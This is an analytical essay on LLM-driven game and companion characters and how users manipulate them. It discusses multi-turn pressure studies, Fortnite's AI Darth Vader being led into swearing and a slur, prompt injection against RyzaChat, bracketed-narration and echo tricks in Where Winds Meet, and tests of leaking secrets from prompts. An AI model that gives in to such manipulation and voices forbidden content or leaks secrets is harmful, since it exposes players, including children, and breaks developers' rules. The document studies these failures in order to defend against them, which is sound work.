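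*The Assistant Axis* contains some evidence on this, though most of it concerns steering, a blunter method than capping that pushes every activation towards the assistant by a fixed amount. When the researchers steered Gemma, which had been playing a sadist and describing how to break people's will, it dropped the character entirely and explained that it was an AI and could not engage in harmful behaviour. Capping changed the character less. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused when the user asked for something unethical.

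That is a good result when the user wants real criminal advice. But a villain in a game may need to threaten the hero, lie to her and plot against an imaginary king, none of which helps anyone commit a crime. The paper's tests of capping cover jailbreaks, general ability and troubled conversations, so they can't show whether a capped model would still play such scenes convincingly. The best floor in the paper lay close to the default assistant's typical position, which would seem to leave little room for a character meant to be nothing like an assistant.

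Even without any cap, models play villains less well than other characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 characters, divided equally between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Judge models deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the paragons to 2.62 for the villains, with most of the drop between the flawed but good characters (3.14) and the egoists (2.71). The models were particularly poor at portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression.

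*ANIMASK* (2026) suggests that a character can keep its voice while its conduct changes. In the study, six models replayed forty books and scripts. The personas remained recognisable throughout, but the plots moved away from the originals, and where a persona's wishes conflicted with the model's own tendencies, the model limited what the character did. The effect would probably be stronger for a villain whose conduct is already restricted. He would keep his name and manner of speech but become strangely reasonable whenever the plot needed him to be cruel.

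A developer with access to the activations might do better to measure the character's own typical range, using scenes in which he behaves as written, and limit departures from that range instead. This would protect Joss from fading as well as from corruption. It would also lose some of the safety benefit, because the activations for a poisoner played as written may overlap with those that produce harmful replies. Safety checks on the content of his lines would have to make up for this loss.

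### Do characters weaken, or do users get more chances?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters grew safer as they talked, but their users weren't trying to make them misbehave. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested characters with simulated users who did try. It used 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character suited to that user and a situation that might lead to a particular kind of harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, hate speech, manipulation or attempts to control the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and was told to keep up the pressure whenever the character deflected or reassured them. Ten models played the characters and saw only the character card and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample.

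The average failure rate rose from 9.80% in one-turn conversations (one message and one reply) to 28.14% in seven-turn conversations. The rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Failures at one turn | At three | At five | At seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 3.50% | 5.09% | 5.39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 6.98% | 8.21% | 8.12% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 10.30% | 14.78% | 18.45% |
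| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 35.08% | 44.05% | 49.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 40.49% | 51.30% | 57.91% |
| Average of all ten | 9.80% | 19.71% | 25.08% | 28.14% |

The percentages depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison with three character models, the failure rate was 5.13% when GPT-4o mini applied the pressure and 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did, which is why the researchers chose Gemini. The percentages therefore describe determined, skilful users better than average ones.

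Liao and colleagues conclude that safety risks increase as interactions grow longer. This is true of whole conversations, but a conversation counts as a failure if even one reply is harmful, so longer conversations would fail more often even if the risk in each reply stayed the same. The rise in the failure rate from 9.80% to 28.14% could mean that characters weaken under pressure, or only that seven turns give them seven chances to fail.

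Suppose that every turn carries the same risk p. The chance of at least one failure in n turns is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A constant risk of about 4.6% per turn gives 28% after seven turns, so the observed total could occur even if characters never weakened. The timing of the failures is a better test, because if characters weakened, the first harmful reply should tend to come later than a constant risk predicts. The last column below estimates the risk per turn among conversations that had not yet failed.

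| Turn of first failure | Share of failures at constant risk | Observed share | Estimated risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16.42% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 31% | 40.02% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 28% | 27.64% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 25% | 15.92% | 3.0% |

Only 43.56% of first failures came after the third turn, compared with the 53% that would have if the risk were the same at every turn. The risk rose slightly at turns two and three, when the user had just begun to push back, and then fell.

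Of the conversations that lasted a single turn, 9.80% failed, but of those that lasted seven, only about 4.6% failed on the first turn. Although the researchers generated each length separately, the two figures should be similar, because the simulated user's instructions don't specify how long the conversation will be. Perhaps the judge, which has to quote at least one harmful passage, sometimes quotes a blatant later reply and omits a milder one from the first turn. If so, failures begin even earlier than the table shows. A constant risk of 9.8% per turn would produce failures in 51% of seven-turn conversations, far more than occurred.

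None of this rules out weakening, because the averages combine very different models and situations. Suppose that half of all conversations can never go wrong, while in the other half the risk climbs from 20% at the first turn to 22% at the second and 24% at the third. Vulnerable conversations drop out as they fail, so safe ones make up a growing share of those that remain. The average risk per turn then falls from 10% to 9.8% and then 9.2%, even though every vulnerable character is getting weaker. Such an effect is quite likely here, because failure rates at seven turns range from 5% to 58% between models. Analysing the timing of first failures separately for each model would remove part of the problem, though differences between situations would remain.

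The rising total is therefore weak evidence that characters wear down. The distinction hardly matters to a persistent user, since more attempts bring more successes either way, but it matters to a developer choosing a remedy. If pressure gradually weakens a character, repeating the persona or starting a fresh session should help. If each message has the same chance of succeeding, a fresh session won't reduce that chance, and the developer needs something that checks every reply.

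Liao and colleagues built a guard model, CompanionGuard, by training Llama-Guard-3-8B on the failures they had collected. They cut each failed conversation just after its first harmful reply to make an unsafe example. If there was an earlier reply, they also cut the conversation at that point to make a safe example. CompanionGuard correctly judged 73.51% of the examples held back from training. The best existing guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 59.63% when given the same list of harms. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.01% without special training, but it was worse than CompanionGuard at naming the kind of harm, and running such a large model on every reply would presumably cost much more.

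CompanionGuard performed worse on real conversations from companion apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 77.46 out of 100 on the researchers' own examples to 59.32 on one set of real conversations and 41.96 on another. It also raised a false alarm on 27.05% of the safe examples. An app that blocked every flagged reply would interrupt many harmless conversations, though perhaps fewer than that figure implies, because all the safe examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong.

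## Getting voiced and licensed characters to say forbidden things

CompanionGuard and similar tools check the text of a character's replies. In Fortnite, players heard Darth Vader's replies in the voice of James Earl Jones, and many of them posted recordings. Within about 90 minutes of his release, players had a clip of him swearing. When a character that famous says one forbidden word, it embarrasses several companies, however well he behaves otherwise.

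### A licensed voice with no fixed script

Epic Games added the talking Vader on Friday 16 May 2025. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and hold down a button to speak to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 voice model spoke them, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). Jones, the voice of Vader in the films, had died the year before. He had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, and his family approved the Fortnite version. Disney, which owns Star Wars, promised that the feature would protect creators, players and its own intellectual property.

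Epic told Game File that it had built system instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its community rules or could harm players. Children under 13, or under a higher age where their country sets one, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. If a player kept trying to make him break his instructions, he would eventually leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session. People who searched the game's code published what they said were some of his rules. Kotaku mentions bans on romantic banter, gambling and talk of V-Bucks, the game's currency, and Game File adds politics, negative body image and several kinds of abuse.

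These statements describe what Epic built, but not how it tested Vader before release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers missed the tricks that players soon found, or whether the testers knew of them and Epic accepted the risk.

In its charge over Vader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained that Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, had replaced performers' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining over terms, Aftermath reported. The complaint concerned labour and did not depend on Vader's swearing. The union said it welcomed the right of performers and their estates to control digital replicas.

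### The first morning

The update that added Vader went live at 7 am Eastern time, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit swearing at Vader while demanding to know what he ate. He repeated the swear word when he told her that such vulgarity did not become her. About 40 minutes later another player posted a clip in which Vader said a homophobic slur, apparently in answer to a question about British slang for cigarettes.

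Epic replied publicly to both clips. It wrote that it had fixed the swearing with a hotfix, a quick correction to a live game, and that "this shouldn't happen again". That post appeared at 11:19, but the fix may have come much earlier, because GamesRadar+ quotes Epic as saying it took less than 30 minutes. About the slur, Epic wrote that Vader "was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens' in this context" and that another hotfix should stop him responding that way.

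Kotaku reports that players got Darth Vader to say the slurs after Epic had patched out the expletives. The times fit that order, although a clip's posting time doesn't show when it was recorded. Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* also describes players finding workarounds while Epic patched.

### What the clips can establish

Epic's replies confirm that Vader swore and that he answered the cigarette question in a way Epic didn't want, though neither reply quotes him. Nearly all the other evidence comes from players' clips. PinkNews reports racist and homophobic slurs, and references to pornography and the court case against the rapper Diddy. Kotaku transcribes a long list of lines, including one in which Vader dismisses Pride Month as a "fleeting celebration of identity" and tells the player to cling to his delusions.

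Some of these lines broke no obvious rule. In one clip, Vader stands near an officially licensed Jeep and tells a player that the Force is a far better ally than any Jeep Wrangler. He is in character, and no filter for offensive language would catch the line, but the car's maker might object to it. In another, he breaks character by claiming that Anakin Skywalker was his student, when Vader is Anakin Skywalker.

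Disney said that Epic stored neither the audio nor transcripts of these conversations. This sensibly protected players, many of them children, but it also means there should be no record to check a clip against. A player can cut out the question that led to a line, or the twenty attempts that failed. He could also fake the whole clip with another voice model, though there is no sign that anyone did so with the two clips Epic responded to. The clips are good evidence of what Vader could be led to say, but they don't reliably show how often he said it, because they leave out unsuccessful attempts and everyone who tried and got nothing. This matters when researchers count the character's failures across many users.

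### Repetition, puns and innocent questions

Loserfruit's clip is an example of repetition. Vader stayed in role, quoting the swearing to express disapproval. Models easily echo a user's words, which is often good dialogue. A rule against swearing doesn't settle whether the character may quote someone else's swear word. People treat quoting differently from swearing, as when a teacher reads out a rude note to the pupil who wrote it, but anyone who hears a ten-second clip just hears Darth Vader swear.

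Users can get a character to say something obscene through innuendo, without any forbidden word. PC Gamer mentions evidence that Vader fell for an old schoolyard joke, a man's name that sounds obscene when said aloud. In a clean version, a traveller tells Joss, the gate guard, that his name is Al B. Back. It looks like a name in writing, but when Joss calls it out, people hear "I'll be back".

The question about cigarettes relied on harmless-looking context. The word is slang for a cigarette in Britain and a slur in America, so the question had an accurate, inoffensive answer, which the model gave. A Sith lord has no reason to know British slang, and a puzzled or contemptuous reply would have suited Vader better. *CHARM* found the same tendency with factual questions.

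None of these players had to tell Vader to ignore the developer's instructions. One swore at him, one seems to have introduced a man with a funny name, and one asked about slang. Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's therefore helps less here than against an open attempt to override them. The model has to detect that an ordinary request will lead it to break a rule and, for the pun, predict how its answer will sound aloud.

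### What a text filter can miss

An output filter usually runs on the text of a line before the voice model speaks it, so it can check spelling and meaning but not sound. Vader's swearing and slur are weak evidence that such filters can't work, though commentators tend to treat his failures as proof. Both words have fixed spellings, so a simple list of banned words would have caught them. Epic hasn't explained how its filters worked. Perhaps its list lacked these words, or perhaps its filter assessed whole sentences and allowed these two because one was a reproach and the other was about tobacco.

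The weakness of a word list is that it blocks a word whatever it means. This matters little for Vader, who doesn't need British slang, but a game set in a Victorian dockyard might need some of the same words. A guard model that reads the whole exchange can tell the two uses apart, but because it relies on context, a player can fool it by supplying an innocent one. For a character whose clips will be shared without their context, a word list is probably the better choice for the worst words. Epic's remark that Vader was only answering a question about carcinogens may well be true, but someone who hears only the answer won't know that.

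Puns defeat both kinds of filter more thoroughly. A name that sounds like an obscene phrase isn't on the list of banned words, and a guard model treats the sentence as being about a man. Speech recognition can cause the problem before the model has written anything, because it picks a likely spelling for the sounds and may turn an obscene phrase into an ordinary surname. The check on the player's message then finds nothing wrong, but the phrase is audible again once the voice model runs the words together.

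Transcribing the finished audio and checking the text may not catch a surname that sounds like a banned phrase, because the software could write down the same respectable surname. A better check would convert the reply into phonetic symbols, ignore the gaps between words, and look for the sounds of banned phrases. It would raise false alarms, since innocent sentences sometimes contain rude sounds across a word boundary, and it would delay a character who is supposed to answer at once. It would also miss innuendo that contains no rude words or sounds, which a human listener understands from tone and from knowing what the joke is about.

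### Why a hotfix leaves the variants

Suppose a player asks Joss about an old sailors' song, and Joss says a forbidden word when he names it. His developer can quickly forbid either the song or the word. If she forbids the song, players may get the same word by asking about a ship or an inn with the same name. If she forbids the word, asking about the song no longer produces it, but players can look for another word that works the same way, or for a spelling that the voice model pronounces identically. Either fix removes only one question or one answer, and leaves Joss just as willing to discuss any innocent subject a player raises.

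Epic's two public replies were similarly narrow. Epic said that the swearing shouldn't recur and that Vader shouldn't respond to that prompt in that way. It mentioned no broader change, though it may have made one without announcing it. Reports that players kept finding workarounds suggest that at least the first fixes didn't cover much beyond the behaviour in the clips that prompted them.

Hotfixes are still worth making because they stop thousands of people from copying a trick they have just seen on X, and copying probably accounts for much of the traffic once a clip becomes popular. A developer can also fix a whole kind of failure, for example by telling the character never to repeat insults or explain slang, but broader rules make the character less responsive to what players say. Because Vader would talk about almost anything, players could get him to acknowledge Goku, a hero from the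 *Dragon Ball* comics, and the reporter at PC Gamer admitted to some delight at hearing it, despite finding the whole affair depressing.

Making Vader leave the squad after repeated attempts limits trial and error. But the software has to detect those attempts, and a question about slang or a man's name is hard to identify as one. The rule is likely to catch players who swear at Vader for ten minutes sooner than players who have seen a trick that works and need to use it only once.

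### Ryza's explicit replies

Fifteen months later a Japanese app had a similar problem with a very different character. *RyzaChat: AI* is a role-playing game for phones in which the user talks to Ryza, the young alchemist heroine of Koei Tecmo's *Atelier Ryza* games. SpiralAI, a Tokyo start-up, developed it under an official licence and released it in Japan on 25 August 2026. The game has no fixed scenario, and the conversation moves the travel, alchemy and fighting forward (Tsushima, 2026, *ライザ”とお話しながら冒険を楽しめる。AIチャットRPG『ライザと創るあなただけのひと夏の夢物語』配信開始*). The app can read Ryza's replies aloud in the voice of the actress Yuri Noguchi.

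SpiralAI had tried to reassure fans beforehand. 3DM's *《莱莎的炼金工房》官方授权AI聊天游戏正式上线* (2026) lists the company's five principles: people would make the art, the voice would combine the actress's recordings with synthesis, SpiralAI's own model would write the text, the world would stay faithful to the original, and creators would share in the revenue.

Two days after the launch, SpiralAI issued a warning confirming that players had used prompt injection to force replies Ryza would normally withhold, including out-of-character, explicit or harmful ones (Zotomayor, 2026, *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*). SpiralAI cited Article 8, Section 1 of its terms of service, which forbids users to bypass technical restrictions or use generated messages for obscene purposes. It also objected to some users extracting character art and voice clips from the app's files, which it classed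 as reverse engineering. It planned to act with the "relevant authorities" in serious cases.

梅林 (2026) gives a more restrained account of the same statement in *「ライザAI」、配信開始2日で不正利用を警告 生成AIによる“偽画像”拡散も*, a Japanese report for the news site ITmedia. 梅林 writes that SpiralAI confirmed the extraction of data, but mentions attempts to make Ryza say vulgar things only as something visible on social media. 梅林 also describes the people SpiralAI would work with more vaguely, in words closer to "the parties concerned", which could mean Koei Tecmo or an app store as easily as the police. The threat may therefore have been milder than it sounds in English.

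Neither report explains how users got the explicit replies. SpiralAI's "prompt injection" seems to cover any message worded to get past the restrictions, which could include patient flirting as well as messages posing as orders from the developer. SpiralAI also said that images and videos of Ryza that it had not made were circulating, and suspected that other people had generated them with AI. A shocking picture of Ryza online therefore does not prove that the app misbehaved.

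### From terms of service to limits on what users type

SpiralAI went ahead with its planned release abroad. On 10 September it opened the app to players in the United States, India, Indonesia and Taiwan and said that more regions would follow (Zotomayor, 2026, *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG releases in the US*). The app now supported six languages, each with its own slang, puns and insults, whereas Vader spoke only English. Restrictions that hold in Japanese may not hold in Hindi, just as Beethoven's refusals in *RoleBreak* didn't carry over from English to Chinese.

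On 29 September SpiralAI announced that it would also restrict what users could type. The headline of Kaneko (2026), *『ライザのアトリエ』チャットAIアプリ『RyzaChat:AI』、入力内容にも制限導入へ*, includes the word "too", presumably because the app already restricted Ryza's replies. According to Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chat RPG developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, SpiralAI said the limits were meant "to protect the integrity of the character and series" and scheduled them for an October update.

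Checking the user's message stops crude requests before they reach the model, so Ryza doesn't have to answer them. This may matter to her owners even when she answers well, since a screenshot of her politely refusing an obscene message still shows her in an obscene conversation. But this check has the same trouble with innocent questions as a check on the reply, and it can't take into account how the model would answer them. It could also block people writing a decent adventure in which somebody gets hurt.

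In October SpiralAI began offering the technology behind the app to other companies. GameBusiness.jp's *SpiralAI、「AIライザ」開発から生まれた「SpiralLLM」提供開始* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised AIs share the work of managing long-term memory, the outcome of battles, the progress of the story and consistency with the original setting. A separate consistency check could well catch a Ryza who suddenly talks like somebody else. It might miss one who says something explicit in her usual cheerful manner, depending on what it compares.

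### A shared squad and a private chat

When a player makes Vader swear, squadmates who did nothing to prompt it hear it too, and some of them may be children. PC Gamer suggests that parents can use parental controls to remove any chance of their child hearing Vader swear. That is true only if the controls also silence his replies to other squad members, and even then the child could hear him swear in clips on social media. Ryza's user, by contrast, is normally alone with her and hears only what he has tried to make her say. Other people hear it when he publishes the result.

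Owners and performers have an interest even when a user keeps the conversation private. Jones was dead, and his family had agreed to let people of all ages talk to his Vader. Noguchi is still working, and an app that reads explicit replies aloud would presumably read them in her voice, which she can object to even though she agreed to voice Ryza. SpiralAI's warning emphasises terms of service and intellectual property, so it addresses these interests more directly than a hotfix does, but it can't stop a user who never posts anything and doesn't care about the terms.

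Vader's role also permits more than Ryza's. He is a villain, so he can threaten and belittle players without breaking character, and his makers had to worry mainly about particular words and subjects. An explicit reply from Ryza breaks the content limit and, in her owners' view, her character too. They do accept some suggestive content, since the September release included a swimsuit outfit that seems to be reserved for paying subscribers, but they chose that version of her, which follows an official illustration. A list of forbidden words captures little of the difference between what they accept and what they reject, and a model would need a fairly detailed account of what Koei Tecmo considers in character for Ryza.

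## Getting secrets and quest rewards out of game characters

Darth Vader's swearing embarrassed Epic but did not affect the match. In *Where Winds Meet*, a free martial-arts game set in tenth-century China, players could also earn friendship ranks and gifts by talking to characters. Everstone Studio developed the game, and NetEase published it worldwide in November 2025.

Writers scripted most of the game's dialogue, but some characters open a chat window where the player can type or speak freely. A short on-screen hint describes the character's problem. For example, Zhao Dali, a guard, believes he will never find a wife, and the player is supposed to give him hope. If the conversation goes well, he becomes the player's friend and regularly sends presents. Players soon found much quicker ways to befriend these characters.

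### Invented actions and echoed words

The characters describe their own gestures in brackets, and a player called Proximis tried using brackets too. A character named Lie Buxi was looking for her two brothers, so Proximis wrote in brackets that both suddenly appeared. She accepted this and thanked the player. A similar line about her father also worked, and the game marked the quest as complete, according to Notebookcheck's *Players learn how to outwit every NPC in Where Winds Meet*.

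Another player, Hakkix, repeated the end of whatever a character said as a question, which is how Solid Snake, the hero of the *Metal Gear* games, tends to talk. Asked to find a buried treasure chest, the player asks, "The buried treasure chest?" After enough of this, the character thanked the player and ended the conversation, though PCGamesN couldn't tell whether it did so out of confusion or exasperation.

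The two tricks probably work for different reasons. Proximis asserted that something had happened and the model accepted it, but Hakkix asserted nothing. Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* suggests that language models are trained to keep a conversation moving towards a resolution. The explanation may be simpler for some characters, who only need someone to listen. AllThings.How's *Why Qin Caiwei Is So Hard to Befriend in Where Winds Meet*, a players' guide, reports that saying "go on" several times is often enough to get such characters through their stories. Repeating a character's last words as a question also makes the player seem to be listening.

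How much work the players avoided is also unclear. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests* contrasts Proximis's trick with searching the map for the brothers. But Spilled describes these chats as conversational mini-games with no quest conditions outside the chat, in which a player might help a merchant store food by suggesting a cellar. If Spilled is right, there were no brothers on the map, and a player who wrote a long, careful account of tracking them down would have invented them just as Proximis did. Proximis may therefore have put in less effort without skipping any part of the quest.

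In a clearer failure, a player gained reputation by promising food to a hungry family without handing any over, according to AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet’s AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed*. The game could have withheld the reputation until the player delivered the food.

### A dead child and a bottle of ketchup

Some players were more interested in the story than the reward. One told Zhao Dali that she was pregnant with his child, demanded child support, and then told him that the child had died. Zhao accepted all of it and wept over his failure as a father. When the player told him he was a chatbot in a game, he gave a monologue about being a chained guard in a void. His friendship with the player rose by several ranks during these exchanges.

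PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* recounts that another player asked Zhao what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. Zhao suggested deep-frying the potatoes, then conceded that nobody in Song-dynasty China knew of tomatoes (potatoes were unknown there too). *CHARM* found the same pattern, in which a model recognises the limit of a character's knowledge and answers anyway.

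Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) describes a player who seems to have told a character that her husband was dead before starting a fairly mild sex scene with her. She treated his bracketed sound effects as real events, much as Lie Buxi had treated the arrival of her brothers.

An invented event like this does little lasting damage to the game's world. A button at the top of the chat clears the conversation, which also removes Zhao's child, although some characters later send messages that refer to earlier talks. The friendship rank lasts longer because the game stores it outside the conversation and uses it to determine who gets presents.

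### Small presents and no public answer

The presents are modest, and the main story doesn't depend on them. Zhao's include a card that raises the player's Musicality by one point, and an officer named Li Laizuo sends a book that adds a point of Intelligence, according to AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*. Other characters send currency or common materials, and friends also count towards completion goals in some regions. The guides that list the rewards don't support Outlook Respawn's description of them as "high-value", though they do add up because each new friend sends gifts weekly.

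Neither Everstone nor NetEase seems to have commented publicly on the tricks. A notice to players on 23 November, *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet* (2025), promised to address areas where the game had fallen short, but the promise was too general to show whether it covered the tricks. The developers spoke to 80 Level at the Game Developers Conference in 2026 about the map, motion capture and historical research, but not about the chat characters.

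The only sign of a change comes from players, some of whom returned after a few days and found the characters harder to distract, with boatmen who would talk only about boats. Everstone may have tightened the prompts, but a few players' impressions can't establish that. Such a change would do more to prevent distractions such as ketchup than to protect rewards, because a boatman who talks only about boats may still accept a bracketed announcement that his boat is mended.

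### How a claim becomes a reward

Everstone hasn't published its code, so outsiders can only infer the exact fault in *Where Winds Meet*. The likely mechanism is easier to follow with Joss, the invented gate guard who gives a pass to anyone who brings him a wolf pelt.

Suppose a player with no pelt writes in brackets that she drops one at Joss's feet. Joss picking it up would fit the story so far, so the model may well write that he does and set the give_pass field to true to match. The game's code then reads that value and gives her a pass.

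```
reply = model(persona, conversation, message)
speak(reply.speech)
if reply.give_pass:
    add "gate pass" to player.bag
```

The model has kept the story consistent, and the code has followed the field. The trouble is that true means only that the player brought a pelt in the conversation, while the code treats it as proof that she brought one in the game. A better design looks in her bag before it calls the model:

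```
has_pelt = "wolf pelt" is in player.bag
reply = model(persona, conversation, message, has_pelt)

if reply.give_pass and has_pelt:
    remove "wolf pelt" from player.bag
    add "gate pass" to player.bag
    speak(reply.speech)
else if reply.give_pass:
    speak("Show me the pelt first.")
else:
    speak(reply.speech)
```

This version uses has_pelt twice. Giving its value to the model makes Joss more likely to say something that fits the facts, but the player may still persuade him to say otherwise. The pass is safe because the code checks has_pelt again before it gives anything away. Taking the pelt stops the player from using it twice.

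The middle branch handles cases where a player has tricked the model. Without it, Joss would say he was handing over a pass and then not do it, which looks like a bug. The software should also record the stock line in the conversation history instead of the model's line. Otherwise, the model's next reply will continue as if Joss had handed over the pass.

A developer can simplify this further by removing the field. The player hands over the pelt with an ordinary button, the code makes the exchange, and the model only writes what Joss says about it. The player loses the pleasure of doing it all in conversation, but few players would mind that for a routine delivery.

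### What the model may judge

The game should use its stored state to check whether the player carries a pelt, what level she has reached, and whether Lie Buxi has brothers and where they are. Zhao Dali's hope exists only in the conversation, so the game state can't show whether he feels more hopeful. It makes sense to have a language model judge this, because players can encourage him in thousands of ways that no developer could list in advance.

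Persuasion often relies on factual claims, however, and these needn't be true. One player raised Zhao's friendship to its maximum by convincing him, presumably falsely, that a nearby character, Du Qiaoxian, secretly loved him. Players are even told, in Li Laizuo's hint, to pose as a leader of his order. Allowing only true statements to persuade characters would spoil a game like this.

The developer can instead limit what a lie changes. Zhao may believe that Du Qiaoxian loves him, and his mood may improve, but her feelings in the game state should not change. Likewise, Joss may believe that the traveller has a pelt in her bag, and may speak to her more kindly, but the code still does not issue a pass.

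Brackets make even persuasion harder to judge, because they let the player narrate. Lie Buxi can ask a traveller who says she has found the brothers where they are, but if she writes in brackets that they have appeared, she is speaking as the story's author and Lie Buxi has no reason to doubt her. The bracketed line also looks just like the character's own stage directions. Ye and colleagues found that models rely on how a passage sounds, which may explain why bracketed lines work so well.

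The game could remove bracketed text or present it to the model as words spoken aloud. Either change would also take away harmless gestures such as a bow, and players could still narrate without brackets. Some characters already resist bracketed narration. Qin Caiwei, who wants to tell her life story, tends to answer a bracketed declaration of friendship by saying that she and the player haven't reached that point yet. The guide still recommends listening to her first, then writing the happy ending in brackets.

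Epic's tools let a developer have the model judge persuasion and the game's code check facts. In Epic's example of city gates, the developer could define a true-or-false field called "convinced", which the model sets once the player has proved her worth. A function in the game's code then checks her level and opens the gates only if it is also high enough.

Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* adds a similar test to its password and riddle locks, using code to check the player's progress level after the model has judged her answer. But developers have to write such checks themselves. The sample script in Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* prints the model's values to a log and leaves a comment where the game logic should go. If a developer adds code there that opens a gate based only on the model's output, the game will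 have the same flaw as the first version of Joss. Epic's safety layers are unlikely to flag a player who politely lies about her level, because the lie isn't offensive.

### The nobleman and the Shadow Council

Secrets are harder to protect with code than items such as a gate pass. If a character wrongly agrees to hand over a pass, the game's code can still withhold it, but the player learns a secret as soon as the character says it. An output filter can look for particular words, but a character can also reveal a secret by hinting at it or by refusing too pointedly to discuss it.

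*Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* tested whether a prompt could stop a character from revealing a secret. Researchers at Hiroshima University created John, a nobleman who had once belonged to the Shadow Council, and instructed him never to tell the protagonist this. The character ran on a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 30 messages that asked about the Council directly, tried to win John's trust or ordered him to ignore his instructions, and they sent each one in a fresh conversation. They labelled the replies by hand and counted three leaks.

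None of the three is a plain confession. When a message asked John to trust the speaker and say whom he really worked for, he replied, "I seek the Shadow Council's knowledge for the good of all." That is suspicious, but an outsider could also seek the Council's knowledge. When a message dictated a confession for him to repeat, he instead exclaimed that he couldn't believe the other person had been a member. In the third case, he answered a demand to confess everything by mentioning whispers of the Council.

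The number of leaks depends on what the secret was. If it was John's past membership, a strict count is probably zero, though one reply hinted at it strongly. If the Council's existence was also secret, the first and third replies revealed it, because the player's messages hadn't named the Council. The second reply didn't, because the player had already named it. The researchers count a reply as a leak if it "revealed or acknowledged" the secret, a definition loose enough to include a rumour.

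The other 27 replies might not all have been safe either, because the method counts an explicit refusal as a success. A guard who says he is forbidden to discuss the mill drain has told the player where to look. A designer might be pleased with John's remark about whispers, since a nervous nobleman in a mystery game should let such things slip.

Even by the researchers' own count, three leaks in 30 tries would fit a true rate of about 2% to 27% if the messages were a random sample of what players say. They weren't, and real players can ask follow-up questions. The test shows that a small model sometimes mentions things it should keep secret, but it doesn't establish how often a character would confess. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 296 of 363 models revealed a random code from their system prompts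 at least once, and advises developers not to store secrets there.

### Adding the secret once the player has earned it

Joss's prompt contains the sentence about the captain and the smugglers from the player's first message, so keeping the secret depends on the model never using that sentence at the wrong moment. If each message had a 1% chance of drawing it out, a player who made 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting it. One success is enough, since the player can post the answer for everyone else.

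The model can't repeat a secret that isn't in its prompt. The developer keeps the secret in the game's data, and the code adds it to the prompt only when the game state records that the player has earned it, perhaps by rescuing the captain's daughter. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* confirms that developers can add and remove prompts while the game is running. Until the secret is added, players can't get it out of Joss through flattery or impersonation, although they might guess it.

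Keeping the secret from the model can weaken the story, because Joss won't behave like a man with something to hide. He won't look away, for example, when somebody mentions the mill drain. He may also invent a secret if the player insists that he has one, and send her to investigate the baker. The developer can give the model the behaviour without the reason, by writing that Joss grows short-tempered when anyone asks about the mill. A player who extracts that instruction gets only a clue, which the game meant her to find anyway. The developer can add further clues in stages, each after something the player has done.

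If several players share one conversation with Joss, adding the secret for one exposes it to all of them. The method also protects only secrets the model hasn't learned in training. A model playing Darth Vader, for example, is likely to know his family relations even if the developer leaves them out of the prompt.

Passwords should be handled the same way. If the model has to judge whether a player knows the password, its prompt has to contain the password. The model could instead pass the player's word to the game's code, which would compare it with the stored password. This is harder with riddles, because players may phrase a correct answer in many ways.

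### A second model as referee

In *Where Winds Meet*, the outcome of a conversation seems to be decided within the conversation itself. *CriticaLLM* instead puts a second model, the judge, in front of the game master in a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons*. When a player types an action, the judge receives it along with a description of the room, what the character can see and the current state of the game. It then answers a series of questions about whether the action fits the rules and the story. Only actions that pass reach the game master, and the player gets an explanation when one is rejected.

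The researchers tried to persuade the judge to allow forbidden actions. They used 11 kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, jokes, urgency, false claims about the rules and imitation of the judge's output format. They wrote ten messages of each kind and submitted each one 20 times to each of four models, for 2,200 attempts per model. The judge usually refused. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, allowed forbidden actions much more often than Gemma 2, with nine billion, so a larger model isn't necessarily stricter. All four models are now old.

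Nine experienced players also tried the whole system. The judge rejected something from each of them, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. Six also found the checks useful for immersion. But when asked whether the checks were easy to bypass, six answered "yes" or "rather yes", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the judge as robust. Nine people are too few to establish whether it is, but they could change tactics as they played, which a test using a fixed list of messages doesn't allow.

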